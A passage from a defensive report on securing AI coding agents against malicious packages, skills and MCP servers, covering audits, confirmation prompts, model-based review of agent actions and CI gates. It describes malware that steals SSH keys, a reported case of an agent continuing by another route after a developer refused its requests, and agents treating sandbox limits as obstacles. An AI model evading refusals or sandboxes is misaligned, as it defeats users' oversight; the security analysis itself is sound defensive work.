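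The second part is a wrapper around `npx skills add`. It is a shim, a program that the shell finds in PATH before the real command, like those that Safe Chain installs on build servers. The audit runs before anything reaches the agent's skill folder, but it missed about a quarter of the malicious skills in its own test. SkillGate logs each decision with the patterns that matched, so an administrator can later see why it allowed a skill.

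The shim covers only that installer, so it doesn't run if the agent clones a skill from GitHub. It probably also wouldn't run if the agent started the same installer through a different program, such as Bun's bunx.

Neither part checks the code of an MCP server. When a configuration entry starts a server with npx, the package runs before the proxy receives any reply from it. A malicious server could upload the user's SSH keys and then answer every request normally. A registry proxy like those of Thinkst and Replit is better placed to catch this, because npx has to download the package through it. Safe Chain's replacements for npx and uvx could also catch it if the agent program starts with them in its PATH.

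### Checks by marketplaces and administrators

Marketplaces can audit an extension before any agent installs it, and the three below treat a bad result differently.

| Marketplace | Auditor | Response to a malicious extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | ClawScan, using findings from two other scanners | Blocks it |
| skills.sh | Gen, Socket and Snyk | Hides it from search and shows a warning on its page |
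| Anthropic, Enterprise plans | Claude | Blocks it unless an authorised person allows that version |

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the three parts of ClawHub's current audit. NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scan for suspicious features, and ClawHub's ClawScan assesses their findings. ClawScan also checks whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents are consistent with each other. A skill that publishes posts may need access to the user's account, so it might get the status "Review" even if nothing suggests malice. Leaving the decision to ClawScan makes sense because SkillSpector alone advised against so many of ClawHub's skills. OpenClaw says that passing the audit does not guarantee that a skill is safe.

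Two of ClawHub's statuses, "Pending" and "Error", mean that an audit hasn't finished or couldn't be completed. OpenClaw doesn't tell users how to respond to either status, although attackers have benefited from missing verdicts on ClawHub before. The agent program had a similar flaw. According to Rapid7, versions of OpenClaw before 2026.3.31 didn't block a plugin when its security scan failed, so a user could ignore the warning and install it.

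Three security companies independently audit the skills on skills.sh. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that the installer has shown their results before each install since version 1.4.0. This helps a person who reads them, but an agent running the installer with `-y` may continue regardless. The auditors also disagree. On 16 June 2026, Gen rated a skill that finds and installs other skills as safe (skills.sh, *npx-skills*, 2026), while Snyk rated it a medium risk (skills.sh, *Security Audit*, 2026). Both had noticed that it downloads skills from GitHub. Gen gave weight to the official source and to a step that asks the user first, while Snyk objected that the skill can fetch instructions from any repository.

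In November 2026, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* reported that Anthropic scans skills and plugins for malware only for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this. Novaknown adds that the Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for ten seats it doesn't need. Anthropic's smaller Team plan includes the marketplace but not the scan.

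The scan starts when somebody uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, and it usually takes one to two minutes. Claude reads the contents and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". If the result is "warn", users must acknowledge the warning before they can use the skill or plugin. Anthropic turned the scan on by default for Enterprise customers who hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. Anthropic publishes no error rates on the help page.

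Uploading the same files again returns the stored result, so users can't keep rescanning them in the hope of a better verdict. But they can edit the skill and upload it again, and even a trivial change might produce a different verdict.

The scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that those servers share, or anything the organisation had before turning the scan on. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* adds that skills uploaded through Anthropic's programming interface aren't scanned. The scan also doesn't work for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, require Anthropic to retain no data, or use its settings for US health-privacy law. These organisations probably include some of the customers with the strictest security needs.

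Novaknown recommends managed settings in Claude Code that limit developers to an allowlist of marketplaces and stop skills from running shell commands. This seems to contradict its claim that companies on the Team plan can enforce nothing except turning off skill creation. Team owners can also run a private marketplace from an internal GitHub repository, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*. Companies that keep skills in their own repository can scan them with a product such as the one described in JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills*.

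Anthropic also lets organisations require a review before a member shares a skill with colleagues. Everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one, which prevents a harmful update from spreading unnoticed. However, if an approved plugin starts an MCP server through npx without naming a version, the downloaded server can change at the next launch without another review, because the plugin's own files stay the same.

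## Confirmation prompts and how people answer them

Several of the gates described so far end with a confirmation prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Bun shows one when its scanner returns a warning, Supply Chain Firewall shows one for known flaws, and many agents show one before running a shell command. Studies from 2026 suggest that people allow most of what agents propose, including plainly dangerous actions.

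### What a prompt adds to an audit

An audit examines an extension's files and origin, but not whether the user wants it. Suppose a user asks an agent to plot sales figures, and the agent proposes a skill that draws charts and posts them to a public website. The skill does what its documentation describes, so an audit could reasonably pass it. Only the user knows that the figures are confidential. The user may also notice that a package name is wrong, or that the project already has a library for the job.

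A prompt uses this knowledge only if the user can understand the evidence in a few seconds, sees few enough prompts to keep reading them, and has a real option to refuse. In an interview for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a developer described refusing several requests from OpenAI's Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals.

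The same could happen with an install. If a user refuses `pip install` for a suspicious package, the agent might clone the package's code from GitHub instead. Salerno and colleagues suggest that agents let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For installs, users could then choose whether to refuse only that command or to refuse the package altogether.

### A routine command can hide what it does

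Many Python packages distributed as source code contain a script called setup.py, which builds or installs the package. A user who approves a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` lets the script run any code its author put there, even though the command looks routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why an accurate prompt can be uninformative. The prompt shows the command but not the contents of setup.py, so reading the command more carefully wouldn't reveal harmful code.

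They also describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program. A malicious dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key and changes the shell's configuration. The user sees only a request to build the project.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effects clear, with a few reports in both groups. The two problems are related, since unclear prompts give people little reason to keep them on.

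The collection can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works. Most of the cases also don't involve malicious extensions. In one case that involved an install, an agent setting up an MCP server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's other server configurations and access tokens.

### How closely people read

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

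Developers who reviewed their agents' code closely were not much more careful about approving actions. Among the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also face more prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

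These are self-reports, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, low-risk action without looking closely. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allowlists, which remove some prompts.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. When asked about permissions in general, 70% said they paid close attention, so the survey may make people look more careful than they are. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

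Three quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so for unexpected requests. An install that looks like an ordinary step in the task might not seem risky or unexpected.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

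Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with a model's review, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not risking their own files, and people may be more careful on their own machines. The decline over a session fits reports of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading after too many requests, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start.

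Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may find it easier to judge a description of the work than a shell command.

### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

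Users can also write rules in advance, which should reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

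One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowing 8 and sending 10 to the participant. People in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

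| | Approve every action | Model review first | Rules in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that ran | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The group that wrote rules in advance let through more unwanted actions than any other group. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points fewer of them than the group asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). Its 14.5-point gap with the model-review group was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time, although the initial time spent writing them would matter less over a longer period.

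The main reason is that participants rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that those rules prompted them about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, a person had approved 133. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the simulation that the agent should never take a particular action, but then wrote a rule that led to a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

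In the model-review group, the model sent all seven unwanted actions to participants for approval, and participants approved them 46% of the time. If the model had blocked all ten actions it sent to participants, none of the unwanted ones would have run, but neither would three that the tasks required.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later without random assignment, although the original participants alone gave a similar result. The participants had nothing real at stake. Some actions counted as unwanted were also reasonable. For example, 88% of the people asked to approve each action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad to have it.

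People in the first group still refused 60% of the unwanted actions, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. This could explain part of the difference, but the participants and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### None of the studies tested installs

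These studies concern agent actions in general, and none measured how often people refuse a malicious package, skill or MCP server. Anthropic doesn't specify what its dangerous commands were. The closest evidence comes from Salerno and colleagues, whose interviewees mentioned package installation among the requests that made them cautious. One also said they would pay more attention to dependency installs.

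Install prompts might work better than the average prompt, because most people install things less often than they edit files or run tests. But they might also work worse, because a malicious package is usually described as doing exactly what the task requires. A person can recognise that a lounge pass wasn't part of the task, but has no reason to refuse such a package unless the prompt also shows the results of an audit.

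### Showing the command and its effects

The Model Context Protocol has its own consent rules for installing servers that run on the user's machine. Some agent programs let users set up such a server with one click on a link. Since the link contains a command that the program will run, an attacker can hide a harmful command behind a friendly button. The rules in Delimarsky (2025), *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, apply to agent programs that offer one-click setup. Before running any command to install or configure a local server, the program must:

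- show the exact command with all its arguments, without shortening it
- warn that running it may be dangerous
- wait for the user to approve with a deliberate action, such as clicking a button
- let the user cancel, and stop if the user doesn't agree

Without the rule against shortening, an attacker could put a harmful instruction at the end of a long command, outside the visible part of the dialog. Even a complete command can reveal very little. For the weather server in the earlier example, the dialog would show `npx -y weather-mcp`. The user learns the package's name, but not who published it, which version will run or what the code does. The rules also don't require another prompt when npx later fetches a new version. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning. The same warning appears for every server, so people may also stop noticing it.

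A more useful install prompt would include the extension's publisher, exact version, release date and audit result. It could also list expected effects, such as "runs an install script" or "needs your email account". Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. They suggest that agents show which files an action will touch before asking for approval. It is not yet known whether this would improve people's decisions or only make them more confident.

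It is hard to predict what an install script will do, so Zhong and colleagues let the command run and control its effects. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds back every change to the user's files until the user accepts it. In the `cargo build` example, the user doesn't have to approve the build. When the malicious script tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS pauses it and prompts the user to allow or deny access. Almost any user can tell without reading code that a build shouldn't need their SSH key. The change to the shell's configuration stays in a staging area, where the agent or the user can discard it.

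In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes remained staged, so a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the usual setup and had the same success rate. The final review could be long after an install, because one npm install can add thousands of files. YoloFS covers only files, so it wouldn't stop a skill from giving bad advice or sending a message through an account that is already logged in.

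### Approving a narrow scope

Many agents offer "allow once" and "always allow" for each tool. Choosing "allow once" leads to repeated prompts, while "always allow" can permit far more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and adds options between these two.

For each tool call, ConLeash uses a language model to describe four things: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Together these form the boundary of the call, written

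φ = ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, τ, *E*⟩

where *l*ᵢ is the input scope, *l*ₒ the output destination, τ the sensitivity and *E* the set of effects. An earlier approval with boundary φ′ covers the new call only if φ ⊑ φ′, which means that the new call is no broader in any of the four respects. The approval can also name particular folders or recipients. If no approval covers the call, ConLeash asks the user.

Suppose an agent wants to search a sales folder for prices. The user can allow searches in the current file only, or anywhere in the folder. If the user chooses the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new prompt. Users can also write bans in ordinary language, such as "never send files from outside the project to external recipients", and later approvals don't override them.

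Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people who use AI agents. Only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary tool-level prompts. They granted lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash limited the scope of every lasting permission, while the ordinary interface's lasting permissions covered everything the tool could do. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new prompt, and 15 participants preferred ConLeash.

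The study is small, and its main results concern how people granted permission, not whether they refused more harmful calls. A new prompt at the edge of an approved scope gives people another chance to stop an attack, but they can still approve it. The paper's headline delay of 8.2 milliseconds per call covers only the comparison of boundaries. The model takes another 4.69 seconds to describe the call, unless the program can reuse an earlier description.

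ConLeash also assumes that MCP servers aren't malicious, so its results don't show that it protects against harmful extensions. The idea of a narrow scope does apply to installs, since a user could approve one exact version of a package for one project, much as npm approves install scripts by version. Approving everything from a trusted publisher would avoid more prompts, but it would have let through the malicious Axios release, which came from the maintainer's own account.

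### Letting a model answer routine prompts

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced many confirmation prompts with review by a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow low-risk actions such as reading files and editing code within the project. A separate model checks most other actions, including shell commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. Claude receives the reason for any block and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

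| Test of auto mode | Actions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Made-up attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

In the last test, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. But Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on about nine misses.

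Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. It also reports that serious unrequested harm was more common in sessions where people approved actions manually (6.3%) than in auto mode sessions (2.4%). That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and people who approve actions manually may do different work.

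Auto mode's default rules, quoted by software developer Simon Willison, include an exception that lets Claude install dependencies the project's files already list, if Claude hasn't changed those files during the session. The exception doesn't cover package names that Claude chose itself, because the name could be misspelt or the package malicious. This is a sensible way to estimate what the user wanted, since somebody has already chosen the listed dependencies.

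The exception for listed dependencies doesn't show that they are safe. A project that lists Axios and accepts new versions could have installed the malicious release under this exception. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model also receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, so it normally can't read a downloaded package's files. Its review can replace the user's judgement about whether an install fits the task, but the package's contents still need an audit.

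OpenAI's Codex instead uses model review when its agent asks to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that judges these requests. OpenAI uses a separate agent because the main one is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the sandbox's limits as an obstacle. If the sandbox blocks network access, an install from a registry would need this approval. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. Claude Code's users approve a similar share, 97%, so an approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully a person or model reviews requests.

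A model can also classify a tool call as safe when the user has not permitted it. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions in which 291 tool calls went beyond the user's earlier approvals. Auto mode stopped 6 of them and ConLeash flagged 278. Most of these calls were ordinary operations in a new place, such as deleting a folder in another project, so there was no general reason for auto mode to block them. The comparison favours ConLeash because the test measured what ConLeash was built to detect.

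Users can combine confirmation prompts with model review. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, explicit "ask" rules apply before the model's review, so a user could keep a prompt for `npx skills add` and leave routine commands to the model. Install prompts would then no longer appear among dozens of requests to run tests or list files.

### Ten installs a day

Suppose a user's agent installs ten extensions a day on 250 working days a year, or 2,500 a year, and one in 1,000 is malicious, or 2.5 a year. Suppose also that the audit has SkillGate's recall (76.9%) and false-positive rate (1.13%), and that each prompt takes 7.9 seconds to answer. That was the average for people who approved every action in Yan's experiment (142.1 seconds divided by 18 prompts).

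If the agent asks about every install, the user answers 2,500 prompts and spends about five and a half hours a year on them. If it asks only when the audit gives a warning, the expected number of prompts is

2.5 × 0.769 + 2,497.5 × 0.0113 ≈ 1.9 + 28.2 ≈ 30

That is one prompt every eight working days and about four minutes a year. Even at 30 seconds per prompt, the total would be only 15 minutes.

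The number of malicious extensions a user stops depends on how often they refuse them. The table first uses the 13.6% refusal rate of Anthropic's testers for both policies. It then shows the result if a rare prompt with clear evidence raises that rate to 50%. The prompts in the first row show only the install command, without an audit result.

| Policy | Prompts a year | Malicious extensions stopped, out of 2.5 | Harmless extensions blocked by the audit |
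| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask about every install, user refuses 13.6% of malicious ones | 2,500 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Ask on a warning, user refuses 13.6% | 30 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Ask on a warning, user refuses 50% | 30 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Block on a warning without asking | 0 | 1.9 | 28 |

At the same refusal rate, asking only on a warning stops slightly fewer malicious extensions, because users get no prompt for the ones the audit missed. It becomes the safer policy once users refuse more than about 18% of the malicious extensions they are asked about (0.136 divided by 0.769). Anthropic's testers refused about 17% early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, so the threshold doesn't seem hard to reach. But no study has tested this with real install warnings, and users could learn to dismiss those too, since most would be false alarms.

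The time saved is much more certain than the safety gained. The assumed share of malicious extensions is probably too high for someone who installs mainly popular packages, but lowering it would barely change the number of prompts, because nearly all prompts are false alarms. Blocking without asking stops the most malware, but it also stops a harmless install about every nine working days. A gate could stop fewer harmless installs by blocking only when the audit's confidence is high and asking the user about doubtful cases, where their knowledge of the task is most likely to help.

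## Checks in continuous integration

Continuous integration (CI) servers automatically install a project's dependencies, build it and test it whenever its code changes. No one is present to answer a prompt during these installs, which the servers repeat many times a day. Some of the servers hold credentials for publishing the project's packages or changing its cloud servers, so a malicious package installed there can reach the project's own users.

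A check in CI needs a fixed rule for doubtful cases. Bun, for example, ends the install in CI when its scanner returns a warning, instead of asking the user as it does at a terminal. This is safer, but a scanner with many false alarms will break many builds.

### A pull request that adds a package and a skill

CI can still make use of human judgement if people decide before the install instead of during it. Most projects accept changes through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can examine before they become part of the main code. Suppose an agent opens a pull request that adds a charting package and a skill. A pipeline with a gate could handle it in six steps:

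1. The pipeline compares the pull request with the main code and lists every new or changed package and skill, including indirect dependencies.
2. An audit job looks up the packages and scans the skill's files. The job has no access to secrets, and it doesn't install or run anything it examines.
3. If a finding reaches the team's threshold, the job fails and the pull request stays open.
4. A person reads the finding, then either rejects the extension or records an exception in a file stored with the code.
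5. Once the audit passes, a second job installs the packages and runs the tests.
6. After the merge, every build installs the exact versions that the team approved.

The tests have to wait for the audit. On GitHub, jobs run at the same time unless the configuration makes one wait for another. A failed audit can block the merge, but by then a test job running alongside it may have installed the package and run its code.

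The exception file also needs protection, because the agent could add its own exception in the same pull request. A team can prevent this by requiring a particular person's approval for any change to that file or to the pipeline's configuration.

Some malware checks whether it is running in CI and stays inactive there, as Microsoft found with a group of npm packages in May 2026. Passing tests in CI is therefore not evidence that a package is safe on a developer's laptop.

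### GitHub's dependency review

GitHub has a ready-made check for the packages in a pull request, called dependency review. It compares the project's dependencies before and after the change and fails if the change adds one with a known vulnerability. GitHub's *dependency-review-action* explains that any public repository can use it, while an organisation's private repositories need a paid licence. This example combines settings from the official documentation:

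```yaml
name: Check new packages
on: pull_request
jobs:
  check-packages:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - uses: actions/dependency-review-action@v5
        with:
          fail-on-severity: moderate
          fail-on-scopes: runtime, development
          allow-ghsas: GHSA-abcd-1234-5679
```

| Line | Effect |
| --- | --- |
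| `name` | Sets the title that people see in the results |
| `on: pull_request` | Starts the check when somebody opens or updates a pull request |
| `jobs` and `check-packages` | Define one job and give it a name |
| `runs-on: ubuntu-latest` | Runs the job on a Linux machine that GitHub provides |
| `permissions` and `contents: read` | Let the job read the project's code but not change it |
| `steps` | Begins the list of things the job does |
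| `actions/checkout@v6` | Copies the project's code to that machine |
| `actions/dependency-review-action@v5` | Compares the dependencies and looks up known vulnerabilities |
| `with` | Begins the settings for the comparison |
| `fail-on-severity: moderate` | Fails the job for moderate, high or critical vulnerabilities |
| `fail-on-scopes` | Covers development tools as well as packages that the finished program uses |
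| `allow-ghsas` | Ignores one published advisory that the team has accepted (the number here is a placeholder) |

Without the last three settings, the job would fail for vulnerabilities of any severity, but only in packages the finished program uses. Checking development tools too makes sense in CI because test frameworks and compilers run on the build server and could access its secrets.

A failed job blocks a merge only if the repository's owner has made the check mandatory in the branch protection settings. With the `warn-only` setting, the job reports every vulnerability but always succeeds.

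Dependency review relies on published advisories and doesn't scan a package's code, so it will normally pass a malicious package that nobody has reported yet. A team that learns of one before an advisory is published can add it to the `deny-packages` setting, which blocks either one exact version or every version. To catch unreported malware, the pipeline needs a separate audit of the package's contents.

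### Scanning skills in a pull request

Projects often store skills as ordinary files, so a pipeline can scan them without downloading anything from a registry. Cisco's *GitHub Actions* provides a workflow that runs Skill Scanner whenever a change touches the project's skill folder. The workflow fails on any finding rated high or critical and shows the findings next to the relevant lines of the pull request. The basic scan needs no keys, but adding a language model requires a key for the model provider, which the job must hold as a secret.

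NVIDIA's *Gate Your CI* describes a similar gate built on SkillEvaluator, a program that combines SkillSpector with other scanners. CI systems judge a command by its exit code, a number that the command returns when it finishes. Zero means success and anything else stops the job. SkillEvaluator uses four codes, so a team can tell a rejected skill from a broken scan:

| Exit code | Meaning | What to do |
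| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The skill passed every check that can block it | Merge |
| 1 | At least one of those checks failed | Read the report and fix the skill |
| 2 | The command has a wrong setting or an unreadable path | Fix the pipeline |
| 3 | SkillEvaluator itself failed | Run it again |

Code 1 can mean that something is wrong with the skill, or that somebody requested a model's review without setting up a provider. In the second case, the report has the status "incomplete", so the status is worth checking before anyone blames the author.

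NVIDIA suggests running the gate in report-only mode at first, so that contributors get used to its findings before it blocks anything. A team can also use this period to measure false alarms on its own skills, since false alarms were common when Workloft tried SkillSpector.

### Locked versions and unapproved scripts

Builds after a merge should install what the team reviewed. npm projects can use `npm ci` for this. According to npm, the command installs the versions in the lockfile, never changes that file, and stops with an error if it doesn't match package.json. So a malicious release published after the review can't enter through a version range such as "3.1 or later". But `npm ci` will install a malicious version already in the lockfile, and a build step that starts another tool through npx may still download that tool outside the lockfile.

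By default, npm 12 only warns about the unapproved install scripts it skips, and people rarely read the log of a successful build. With `strict-allow-scripts=true`, npm fails the install if any package has an install script that the project's allowlist neither approves nor refuses. This check ignores optional packages that can't run on the current machine, so a macOS-only script doesn't break a Linux build.

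A build step can't approve a script with the `--allow-scripts` flag, because npm treats that flag as an error when it installs a project's dependencies. Approvals have to go into the project's files, where reviewers can see them. The flag `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts` still overrides the whole allowlist, so a reviewer who finds it in a pull request should ask why it is there.

The strict setting works best in a single project's configuration. ApostropheCMS warns that if developers turn it on for their whole user account, the command that creates a new Apostrophe site fails until they approve better-sqlite3, a database package that compiles code during installation.

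### Choosing rules for unattended installs

A team has to decide in advance what the pipeline does in several situations where a person might have used judgement. In each case, more protection means more time or more interruptions.

| Situation | Stricter rule and its cost | Looser rule and its cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scanner is unreachable | Fail the job, so an outage can delay an urgent fix | Continue, so an unexamined extension may get in |
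| The same files come up again | Audit them again, which takes time | Reuse the stored verdict, which may be out of date |
| A pull request changes a few packages | Scan all packages, with more false alarms | Scan only the changes, and miss malware already in the project |
| Somebody accepts a finding | Let the exception expire, so a person has to look again | Keep it forever, even if the reason no longer applies |

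SkillEvaluator fails if a required scanner is missing or returns no valid result. SkillSpector still runs if it can't reach OSV.dev to look up vulnerable dependencies. NVIDIA says the tool uses a small built-in list instead, so a pass is weaker evidence than usual.

During an outage, one reasonable compromise is to fail the build when a pull request adds or changes an extension, but let it continue when every file already has a recent verdict. This would delay new or changed extensions without stopping routine builds.

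Stored verdicts save a lot of time because CI often installs the same packages. If GuardDog audited all 300 dependencies of a web application in each of 40 daily builds, its 13 minutes per build would add up to eight and a half hours a day, nearly all of it spent on unchanged files. The pipeline can avoid repeating these audits by storing each verdict with the content hash of the files. Similarly, the skills pipeline of CNOE, an open-source project for companies' internal developer platforms, records findings with a content hash or revision.

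Reusing a verdict also prevents people or agents from re-running an audit until it passes. If an audit based on a language model has a 77% chance of flagging a malicious skill on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs passes the skill is about 73% (1 − 0.77⁵). Real runs often repeat the same mistake, so the true figure is probably lower.

A matching content hash proves only that the files haven't changed since they were scanned, so the old verdict may still be wrong. The scanner's rules may have improved since then, or somebody may have reported the package as malware. It makes sense to discard stored verdicts when the scanner changes, and to check the list of known malware in every build, since that lookup is quick. The hash also doesn't cover anything the extension downloads later.

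Scanning every package produces far more false alarms than scanning only the changed ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a scan of 300 harmless packages would raise three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95% if the errors were independent. With two changed packages, that chance would be about 2%. This favours scanning only the changed packages in pull requests and running a full scan every night, when a false alarm doesn't hold up anybody's work. The full scan is still necessary to find packages that were identified as malicious after the team added them.

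Later versions of SkillSpector, as listed by Socket, can reduce repeated alarms by storing a baseline of accepted findings, so that scans report only new ones. A baseline can identify findings individually or through a general rule, but a general rule could also hide a future attack that matches it.

GitHub's documented settings for dependency review don't include an expiry date for accepted advisories. A team would have to write a date next to each exception and run its own check for old ones. npm's script approvals partly solve this problem, since they normally cover one version and stop applying when the project upgrades. But they don't expire while the project stays on that version.

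### Reviewers approve more over time

These rules still depend on people to review pull requests and exceptions, and the reviewers' attention may decline. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub in 2025. The data covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months. A review could approve the change, request further work, or only leave a comment.

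The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews, it rose more, from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust does. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so easier reviews are an unlikely cause. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

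The researchers regard the drop in comments as a sign of less careful reading, but better code would also need fewer comments. All four main agents were updated in 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents improved. They also find that a reviewer's experience predicts approval better than the date does, but the two are hard to separate because each person's experience grows over time.

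The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so it doesn't show whether reviewers read more or less carefully. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in their second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change. The increase in approval rate was statistically clear only for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 5.8 to 12.3).

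The study covered pull requests from public projects with at least 100 stars and didn't examine new dependencies separately, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would review a new package or skill. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals from one person. A team could also require a separate approval for new extensions, so that reviewers don't overlook one in a large code change.

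### The Trivy compromise of March 2026

A scanner in CI is itself third-party code, and it may run on a machine that holds secrets. In March 2026 attackers turned Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities, into a tool for stealing credentials. The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks cloud systems. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) considers it plausible that the group was responsible but notes that the name could have been used to mislead investigators.

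Many projects run Trivy through trivy-action, a reusable pipeline step. They usually refer to it by a version tag, a label that the publisher can move to different code. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) describes how attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags to malicious code on 19 March. They did the same to all seven tags of setup-trivy, a step that installs Trivy. Pipelines that used these tags ran the malware at their next build, even though their own files hadn't changed.

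The first half of the 204-line malicious script stole credentials, and the second half ran the normal Trivy scan, so users got the results they expected. On GitHub's machines, the script read secrets from the memory of the program that runs CI jobs. On machines that companies ran themselves, it searched more than 50 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and other valuable files.

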